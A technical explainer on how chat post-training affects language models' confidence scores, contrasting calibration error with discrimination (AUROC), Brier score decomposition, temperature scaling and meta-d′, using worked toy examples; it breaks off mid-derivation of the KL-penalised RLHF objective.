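# Calibration error and the ranking of right and wrong answers in base and chat language models

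## Two ways of judging a model's confidence

A large language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. When the text is an answer to a question, these probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence. People who rely on the answers want this measure to have two properties, though a model can have either without the other. Calibration means that confidence matches how often the answers are right, so answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual values are.

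The distinction matters for understanding how chat training affects a model's confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the largest Anthropic models they tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before chat training. Chat models are usually overconfident, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's answer probabilities became less well calibrated during chat training. Researchers still disagree about whether such training distorts only the size of the confidence values or also how well they rank right answers above wrong ones.

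### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of text. A chat model (an "instruct model" in many papers) is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and converse. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then in two much shorter stages on selected data and long documents. Post-training had three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, continues token prediction on prompts paired with good responses. In the second, preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of responses,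 one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older method with a similar aim. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers first train a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then train the language model to score well with it. Olmo's last step was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a rule-based checker replaces the reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

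Base and chat models are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in the later part of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed. A recent base model measured before chat training may therefore have already seen a good deal of chat-like text.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is any number attached to an answer that is meant to rise with the answer's chance of being right. The most direct source is the model's own token probabilities. At each step the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

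$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp L(y;x)}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp L(z;x)}$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *L(y;x)* is the logit of token *y*, and *V* is the vocabulary. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 15 chat models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with just a letter and a full stop. The models always produced their most likely token, so the probability of the answer letter was the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability the model gave to any token at that point.

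Longer answers have no single deciding token, so Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the log probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Kadavath and colleagues instead showed the model an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, but researchers can still estimate their confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drew ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They used a language model to group answers that were worded differently but meant the same thing. Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using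 semantic entropy*, also computes uncertainty over meanings rather than wordings. Sampling gives coarse estimates, since ten samples can only give confidence in steps of a tenth.

The easiest way to judge a model's confidence is to ask for it as a percentage in the prompt. This works on any chat model, but the replies cluster on a few values. Cacioli cites a result in which more than 78% of stated confidences, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell on three round numbers.

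*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which score it refers to.

### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* between 0 and 1,

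$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 confidence should be right. Real data seldom contain many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against average confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The plot does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a gap based on only a few answers can look alarming.

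Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are *n* answers in *M* bins, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in bin *B<sub>m</sub>*. Researchers calculate ECE differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues describe averaging squared gaps. A small difference between the ECEs in two papers may come only from these choices.

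Suppose model A answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, and 25 of those are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0. Model B gives the same answers, but with a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.85 instead of 0.5. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.35, each for half the answers, so the ECE is their average, 0.22. Model C also gets 70 of the 100 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, so its ECE is 0.

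By this measure, A and C are equally good and B is bad. But C's scores don't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated in this way, by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

### Discrimination

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the score ranks them no better than chance.

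Model A has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 1,125 pairs, the right answer has a score of 0.9 and the wrong one has 0.5. Another 850 pairs are ties, and in the remaining 125 the wrong answer has the higher score. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. Model B has the same AUROC because changing 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.5 to 0.85 does not change the order of the answers. In model C every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

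| Model | Confidence on its answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.99 or 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.7 throughout | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The last column is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it cannot replace the AUROC for judging ranking. For example, C has a better Brier score than B, even though C's confidence scores cannot be used to pick out any of its errors.

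Real models can resemble B. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) report that GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, with confidence well above its accuracy. One confidence score can also be better calibrated while another ranks answers better. Tian and colleagues found that percentages stated by chat models were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities tend to separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does.

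Comparing AUROCs between models takes care because each model is scored on its own errors. A and B give identical answers by construction, but post-training changes some of a real model's answers, and the remaining errors may be easier or harder to spot. Grading mistakes also affect AUROC. Cacioli found that an automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's answers that human judges accepted, and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. After the correction, one model's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792. Grading alone could easily produce a difference that large between a wordy chat model and a terse base model.

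### What each property is good for

The practical use of a confidence score is selective prediction, in which the system answers when the score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers.

With a calibrated score, the user can calculate the threshold from the error rate they will accept. As Plaut and colleagues put it, a calibrated model that answers only when its confidence exceeds 1 − ε will be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, and the user can find this threshold without checking any answers. If the user accepts 20% errors, the threshold is 0.8. Model A then answers the 50 questions where its confidence is 0.9 and gets 10% of them wrong. Model B answers all 100 and gets 30% wrong, which exceeds the limit. Model C stays within the limit because it answers no questions, although it would get 70 right.

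B's user can still find a better threshold with a few labelled questions (questions whose correct answers are known). Plaut and colleagues used 20, which would give about ten answers at each of B's two levels, with roughly nine right in one group and five in the other. The user would then move the threshold above 0.85 and get the same 50 answers as A's user. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) turns this into a general procedure for any score. The procedure estimates the error rate at each threshold on labelled data, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. It doesn't help with model C, because every threshold accepts either all of C's answers or none.

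An AUROC of 0.74 is respectable but less useful than it sounds. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95. According to the same paper, published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated scores.

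Some papers report a different area, the average accuracy as coverage varies. Tian and colleagues call it "AUC", which can cause confusion. This area is about 0.84 for model A and 0.70 for C, so it increases with better ranking. But it also increases with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.95, well above A, though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

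### The claim in three parts

Plaut and colleagues set their results for chat models beside the earlier ones of Kadavath and colleagues for base models and concluded that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information rather than erasing it. They tested no base models themselves. Yona and colleagues take a darker view, in which post-training degrades the uncertainty signal of the base model and preserving it is an open research problem. The optimistic position is really three propositions:

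1. Post-training raises confidence by more than it raises accuracy.
2. It leaves the ranking of right answers above wrong ones largely intact.
3. The miscalibration is therefore recoverable, in the sense that a fitted rescaling of the scores can undo it without new information about individual questions, and the model has not lost its self-knowledge.

Self-knowledge here means information in the model that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. It does not require introspection. Kadavath and colleagues worried that a model trained to predict its own success might only learn which questions are hard for everyone. Under this definition, that would still count as self-knowledge if it distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

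Evidence for the first proposition is not evidence for the second. If post-training turns A into B, all three hold. If it instead turned A into a model with the same 70 right answers and a confidence of 0.95 on all 100, the ECE would be 0.25, close to B's 0.22, but the confidences would no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. A rescaling such as temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, could then lower the 0.95 to 0.7 and the ECE to 0, producing model C. Calibration error alone, even when a study reports a successful repair, therefore can't show whether post-training kept the ranking or destroyed it.

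A confidence score may fail to use information that the model contains, which complicates the third proposition. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally from how that representation is read out into an answer, and tests the two with different methods. If post-training lowered the AUROC of the token probabilities, the second proposition would fail for that score, but the information might survive in the model's internal states, where another method could recover it.

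## What rescaling can repair and what it cannot

Models B and C both have worse Brier scores than model A. B's confidence scores rank its right and wrong answers as well as A's do, but they are too high. C's average confidence is correct, but its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling can lower B's Brier score to match A's, but it cannot improve C's.

### Splitting the Brier score

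The calculation behind that claim comes from weather forecasting, where Murphy introduced it in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the answers into groups with the same confidence. Group *k* contains *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *N* answers, all with confidence *p<sub>k</sub>*, and a share *f<sub>k</sub>* of them are right. If the overall accuracy is *f̄*, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

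Reliability grows with the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the model's confidence sorts answers into groups that differ in accuracy, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

The proof starts within a group, where the mean squared distance between the outcomes and *p<sub>k</sub>* equals the variance of the outcomes, *f<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *f<sub>k</sub>*), plus (*f<sub>k</sub>* − *p<sub>k</sub>*)². Averaging the second term over groups gives reliability. Averaging the first gives uncertainty minus resolution, because the variance of all the outcomes together, *f̄*(1 − *f̄*), is the uncertainty, and it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, which is the resolution.

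B's reliability is half of 0.09² plus half of 0.35², or 0.065. A and B both have a resolution of 0.2², or 0.04, because in both models each group's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy of 0.7 by 0.2.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.065 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.17 |
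| C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 on every answer | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

The last column follows from Siegert's simpler derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The recalibrated forecast replaces every confidence with the share of right answers in its group. Reliability is the amount by which this replacement lowers the Brier score. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast's Brier score is lower than that of a constant forecast of the overall accuracy. Recalibration can therefore lower the Brier score by at most the reliability term.

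In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) extend the result to every proper loss, meaning any loss that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. Of all the functions one could apply to a score, the one that replaces each value with the true frequency of right answers at that value has the lowest expected loss. The remaining loss includes a "grouping" term, which measures how much information about the question is missing from the score. If A's two confidence levels are all that anyone could know about these questions, C's Brier score of 0.21 consists of 0.17 of unavoidable loss and 0.04 of grouping loss. Reducing that 0.04 requires a different score from the model, which may well contain the missing information. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) found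 that right and wrong answers with the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) leave different patterns in a model's internal layers.

Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so a researcher has to choose how to group them. If the researcher sorts the scores into bins and uses each bin's average, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score, as Siegert explains, because they describe the averaged forecasts and not the original ones. The choice of bins can also change the results. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different reliability diagrams.

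Their alternative, CORP, forms its groups from the data. It orders the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scored one has the higher share of right answers, until the shares never fall as the score rises. This is isotonic regression, and the merged shares serve as the recalibrated forecast. Siegert's subtractions then give miscalibration and discrimination terms that are never negative, and the decomposition is exact.

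The Niamey forecasts include a real counterpart to B. The ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.234 of a reference forecast based on past climate. But the ensemble discriminated better than the reference, at 0.044 against 0.032, and scored poorly because of a miscalibration term of 0.066. With ideal recalibration, the ensemble would have scored 0.200 and the reference 0.212. This small advantage means little, because there were only 86 forecasts and the recalibration is fitted and scored on the same data. The raw scores still rank the less discriminating forecast first, as they do with B and C.

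Binning also biases ECE. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that a predictor that reports the true probability for each of *n* cases, spread over *m* bins, has a measured error of around √(*m*/*n*) by chance alone. If half the outcomes are positive, a predictor that always reports one half has an error of only about 1/√*n*, because all its cases fall in one bin. It therefore looks better calibrated, although it is less informative. Lu and colleagues also compared versions of an image classifier after temperature scaling, and the trend relating calibration error to predictive quality with 5 bins was reversed with 2,000. The bias could distort a comparison between a base model and its chat version if one of them spreads its confidence more widely.

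The decomposition can also show that a gap survives recalibration. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of two chat models to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They trained one version on unanswerable questions with their passages and the other on the same questions with the passages blanked out, then calibrated both on the same labelled examples. For Qwen2.5-7B on the SQuAD 2.0 reading test, the first version still had a better Brier score (0.088 against 0.106) and AUROC (0.947 against 0.923). Discrimination accounted for about 0.015 of the Brier gap and miscalibration for 0.002. These classifiers predict answerability, not a model's own errors, but the same reasoning applies, since two scores calibrated on the same labels can still differ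 in the information they contain.

### AUROC under a change of scale

Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the scores of the *R* right answers and *t<sub>j</sub>* the scores of the *W* wrong ones. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\Bigr)$$

where **1** is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Now apply a strictly increasing function *g* to every score. If *s<sub>i</sub>* > *t<sub>j</sub>*, then *g*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) > *g*(*t<sub>j</sub>*). If the two are equal, they stay equal, and if *s<sub>i</sub>* is smaller it stays smaller. Every term in the sum keeps its value, so AUROC does not change.

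The same argument applies to selective prediction. Any threshold on the new scores selects the same answers as some threshold on the old ones, so the user has the same trade-off between coverage and error.

If *g* is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, it maps some different scores to the same value, creating ties. Isotonic regression does this whenever it merges groups. Merging lowers AUROC if the higher-scored group was more accurate and raises it if that group was less accurate. In the extreme case, mapping both of model A's scores, 0.9 and 0.5, to 0.7 produces model C. No function of the score can turn C back into A, because C gives every answer the same score.

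The proof does not show that any particular method of rescaling is flexible enough. Calibrating B requires a function that takes 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.85 to 0.5. If each of B's questions has two options, temperature scaling cannot move the top probability below 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only in the limit of infinite temperature, where 0.99 would also become 0.5. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a shift on the log-odds, can produce the required function exactly, with a slope of about 0.77 and a shift of about −1.33. So if a model is still miscalibrated after temperature scaling, the cause may be the method, and the model's ranking of answers may be intact.

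### Temperature scaling can reorder questions

Temperature scaling divides the logits for each question by a positive number, which keeps them in order. The most likely option therefore stays the most likely, and accuracy does not change. AUROC can change, however, because it compares confidence across different questions, and temperature scaling does not always preserve that order.

Write *r<sub>j</sub>* for the probability of option *j* divided by the probability of the top option. At temperature *T* the top probability becomes

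$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} r_j^{1/T}}$$

with the sum running over every option except the top one. With two options the sum has a single term, so a question with a larger *r* has a lower top probability at every temperature, and the order of questions never changes. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a formal proof for this case. With three or more options, two questions can have sums that cross as *T* changes.

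Applying the same temperature to two questions can reverse their order by MSP. For example, a question with option probabilities (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) has a higher MSP than one with (0.45, 0.19, 0.18, 0.18). A temperature of 0.4 sharpens both distributions by raising every probability to the power 2.5 and dividing by the total. The first question's MSP rises only to about 0.53 because its top two options remain close, while the second's rises to about 0.76 because its three weaker options shrink quickly.

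Flattening the probabilities can also reverse the order of two inputs. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, A, B and C, whose top probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38. At a temperature of 0.3 the order becomes B, A, C, and at a temperature of 3 it becomes A, C, B. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of inputs by softmax score only when there are two classes, although *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) states that it leaves the ranking unchanged.

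*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) seems to underestimate how much temperature can change the ranking in practice. It gives the formula above and a three-class example, then concludes that temperature can help only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose sums happen to be equal at the fitted temperature. But two questions swap places when their sums become equal, so every pair that swaps on the way to the fitted temperature ends up in a different order, even if the sums are no longer equal there.

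Some measured effects are larger. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) examined 84 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. They scored each classifier on a scale where 0 means that its confidence ranks predictions ideally for selective prediction and 1 means that it ranks them no better than chance. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the MSP scored 0.44. Choosing a temperature to improve calibration lowered the score to 0.35, and choosing one to improve the ranking lowered it to 0.20. Before its confidence score was tuned, the model could not reach a 2% error rate however many images it declined to classify. After tuning, it could do so while still classifying 55% of them. Of the 84 models, 58 improved noticeably, but VGG16, an older network, gained nothing from any of the methods.

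These are image classifiers with far more options than a multiple-choice question, so the size of the effect probably does not transfer to language models. The direction might not transfer either, because Cattelan and Silva traced the poor rankings to underconfidence, in which a model gives too much probability to its least likely classes, and chat models are usually overconfident. They also found that the method with the best calibration improved the ranking only a little, and that among the methods that still produced probabilities, the one with the best ranking sometimes made calibration worse.

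Their analysis does explain how sharpening changes a ranking. At low temperatures the largest *r<sub>j</sub>* dominates the sum, so the MSP depends more on the gap between the top two options and less on the rest. If post-training sharpens a model's probabilities, its MSP will rank questions more by that gap than the base model's did. Whether this raises or lowers AUROC depends on which ordering better predicts errors. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a slightly higher AUROC with larger logits (about 0.84, against 0.82 to 0.83), but the networks also differed in how they were trained.

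A change in AUROC between a base model and its chat version can therefore come from temperature alone. A researcher can then fully reverse the change if they saved the probabilities of all the options. In the example, raising the sharpened probabilities to the power 0.4 and renormalizing returns the original (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.45, 0.19, 0.18, 0.18). The top probabilities alone, 0.53 and 0.76, are not enough to recover the original values.

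Ranking questions by the difference between their two largest logits avoids this problem, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change that ranking. If a chat model differs from its base model only in temperature, the logit difference will have the same AUROC for both, even if the AUROC of the MSP changes.

### Saturation and ties

Suppose post-training pushed A's two confidence levels up to 0.9999 and 0.996. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.74. But if the researcher records probabilities to two decimal places, both levels become 1.00, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and the AUROC of the recorded scores is 0.5. No function of the recorded scores can separate the two levels again, because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

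Computer number formats also round probabilities. In bfloat16, which is common in language models, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.9985 becomes exactly 1. Storing logits or log probabilities at higher precision avoids most of this loss. Saturation is partly a property of the measurement, because the stored file may omit a distinction present in the model.

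This fix is not available for stated percentages, because the rounding happens in the reply itself. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a respondent who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The ranking is perfect even though the calibration is terrible. If the respondent rounded to the nearest ten, every answer would get 100% and the ranking would be lost. Something similar happened when Servajean and Servajean asked Mistral-Medium to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and it used essentially only two ratings on some tasks. Two levels still carry some information, as model A shows.

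### Different subjects, different distortions

We have assumed so far that post-training changes confidence by the same function on every question. But it might inflate confidence more in some subjects than in others, which can worsen the pooled ranking even if the ranking within each subject is unchanged.

Suppose a base model answers 100 history questions and 100 arithmetic questions, and behaves like model A on both. Its AUROC is 0.74 on each subject and on all 200 questions together. After post-training, it gives the same answers. Its confidences in history are unchanged, but in arithmetic 0.9 has become 0.99 and 0.5 has become 0.9. The AUROC is still 0.74 within each subject, but it drops to 0.68 on the pooled questions.

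A confidence of 0.9 now covers history answers that are right 90% of the time and arithmetic answers that are right 50% of the time. A single rescaling can at best map 0.9 to their average accuracy, 0.7. The pooled resolution is 0.02, half of what it was, and the missing 0.02 is grouping loss in Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's sense. Rescaling each subject separately restores all of the lost resolution. This requires the user to know each question's subject, which is usually clear before the model answers.

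Pooling can also overstate how well a model ranks its answers within a subject. Suppose model A gave 0.9 to every history question and 0.5 to every arithmetic question. Its AUROC within each subject would be 0.5, and the pooled 0.74 would come entirely from arithmetic being harder for it. The pooled score would reflect a real difference in where the model fails, but it wouldn't help someone who asks only about history. Studies that report one AUROC for a benchmark with many subjects combine ranking between subjects with ranking within them, so a difference between base and chat models could come from either.

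### Comparing models that make different mistakes

Post-training also changes some of the answers, which can move AUROC even if no confidence changes.

If model A corrected 15 of the 25 errors it made at confidence 0.5 and kept every confidence the same, it would have 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, or 1,275 pairs. The right answer would have the higher score in 450 pairs, the wrong answer would have the higher score in 200, and the other 625 would be ties. The AUROC would be (450 + 312.5) / 1,275, or about 0.60, down from 0.74, even though accuracy would have risen by 15 percentage points.

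The AUROC fell because the model corrected the errors that were easiest to flag. If it had fixed the 5 errors at confidence 0.9 instead, the AUROC would have risen to 0.83. Resolution is no safer as a measure. Correcting the 15 low-confidence errors lowers it from 0.04 to 0.0025, because the two groups then differ in accuracy by only 10 percentage points. The Brier score stays at 0.17 because an answer given at confidence 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether it is right or wrong.

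Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROCs cannot be directly compared between models with different errors. They prefer curves that plot accuracy against the number of answers rejected, which depend only on the order of the scores. But these curves reflect accuracy as well as ranking, and AUROC was supposed to measure ranking alone.

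Despite the strict conclusion, paired studies of base and chat models can provide some evidence about ranking, because a researcher with both sets of answers can compare the models on questions where they agree. In the example, the two versions of A give the same answer to 85 questions, with an AUROC of 0.65 each, so the comparison correctly shows that the ranking did not change. The comparison leaves out questions on which post-training changed the answer, and those might be where the confidence changed most. Reporting both figures, along with each model's accuracy, would at least let a reader see how much of a difference comes from the errors.

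### The correction from psychology

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with human subjects, whose confidence also tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better on tasks they are good at. Their standard correction is meta-d′, which measures how good at the task an ideal observer would have to be to produce the subject's confidence ratings.

The method comes from signal detection theory and assumes a task with two possible answers. Say the model must decide whether a sentence is negative or positive. In the theory, each sentence produces an amount of internal evidence, a single number. For negative sentences the number follows a normal distribution, and for positive ones it follows another with the same spread and a higher mean. The model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds some criterion, and its confidence grows with the distance from the criterion. The distance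 between the two means, in units of the spread, is d′:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function *z* is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution.

Under these assumptions, d′ and the criterion determine how well confidence can at best separate right from wrong answers. An ideal observer with no bias towards either answer and a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both observers use all the evidence they have, so the second has a higher AUROC only because it has more evidence.

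Meta-d′ is the value of d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence ratings would best match the actual ones. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, while a lower value, such as 0.7, means that some of that evidence was lost between answer and rating.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the", with at least 10,000 sentences for each task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks even though the M-ratio did not. Mistral-Medium had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on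 sentiment, but a lower AUROC.

Meta-d′ is designed to measure ranking with task performance taken out, which is what a comparison of a base model with its chat version needs, but its assumptions are hard to meet. Most of the relevant benchmarks have four options or free answers. Researchers can relabel the answers as right or wrong and compute meta-d′ anyway, but Servajean and Servajean note that this may break the assumptions and that some authors decline to do it. They also cite recent findings that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and on a general tendency towards high or low confidence. The dependence on confidence matters here because chat training seems to produce high confidence. Under the theory, AUROC should also rise with accuracy, but it fell in the example of the improved model A. The correction is therefore reliable only to the extent that the theory matches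 how a model's errors actually change.

### When a distortion is recoverable

A distortion counts as recoverable, then, if it meets three conditions.

1. It acts in the same way on every question, or on every question in a group that the user can recognise beforehand, such as a subject.
2. It keeps different scores different, at the precision of the record. If the user has only a single score, the distortion must also preserve the order. If it is a change of temperature, the order may change, but the user then needs the logits or probabilities of all the options.
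3. The correction fitted on one set of questions still works on the next.

The last condition is empirical, and proofs about AUROC don't address it. Cattelan and Silva found that improvements from tuning on ImageNet carried over to ImageNetV2, a new sample of similar images. They also cite earlier work in which temperature scaling harmed calibration when the data changed.

The conditions apply to the chat model's scores for its own answers. If post-training has changed those answers, rescaling cannot restore the base model's AUROC, which was measured on different answers.

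Whether the user needs labels depends on the goal. Withholding the least confident fifth of the answers requires only their order, so a user of model B could do it without checking whether any are right. Stating a probability requires some knowledge of how often the answers are right, and overall accuracy alone is not enough. Subtracting 0.22 from every score would bring B's average confidence of 0.92 down to its accuracy of 0.70. But the two scores would then be 0.77 and 0.63, where the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.5, leaving an ECE of 0.13.

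More flexible corrections need more labels. One of Cattelan and Silva's methods, which tunes a single number, came close to its best ranking on ImageNet with fewer than 500 labelled images. Isotonic regression, which can fit any increasing curve, needs more. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−2/3</sup> when scores vary continuously, so cutting the error to a quarter takes eight times as many labels. When the scores take only a few values, four times as many are enough. If labels are scarce, Ashukha and colleagues suggest fitting the temperature on a random half of the test set, measuring on the other half, and averaging over five such splits.

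A calibrated base model could in principle replace the labels. When the base and chat models give the same answer, the base model's confidence is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right, and one can fit the chat model's scores to that estimate. Any miscalibration in the base model would carry over to the chat model, and detecting it would require labels.

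## Theories of why post-training raises confidence

Whether rescaling can undo the effect of post-training depends largely on what the training rewards. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), reinforcement learning instead encourages a model to give high probability to high-scoring outputs, however common they are in any training data. Most theories of overconfidence start from this difference, but they differ on which outputs score highly and so make different predictions about the ranking of right and wrong answers.

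### The optimum of reinforcement learning with a penalty

Let π₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the base model gives to response *y* after prompt *x*, and let *r*(*x*,*y*) be the reward for that response. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets how much a departure costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximises *J*:

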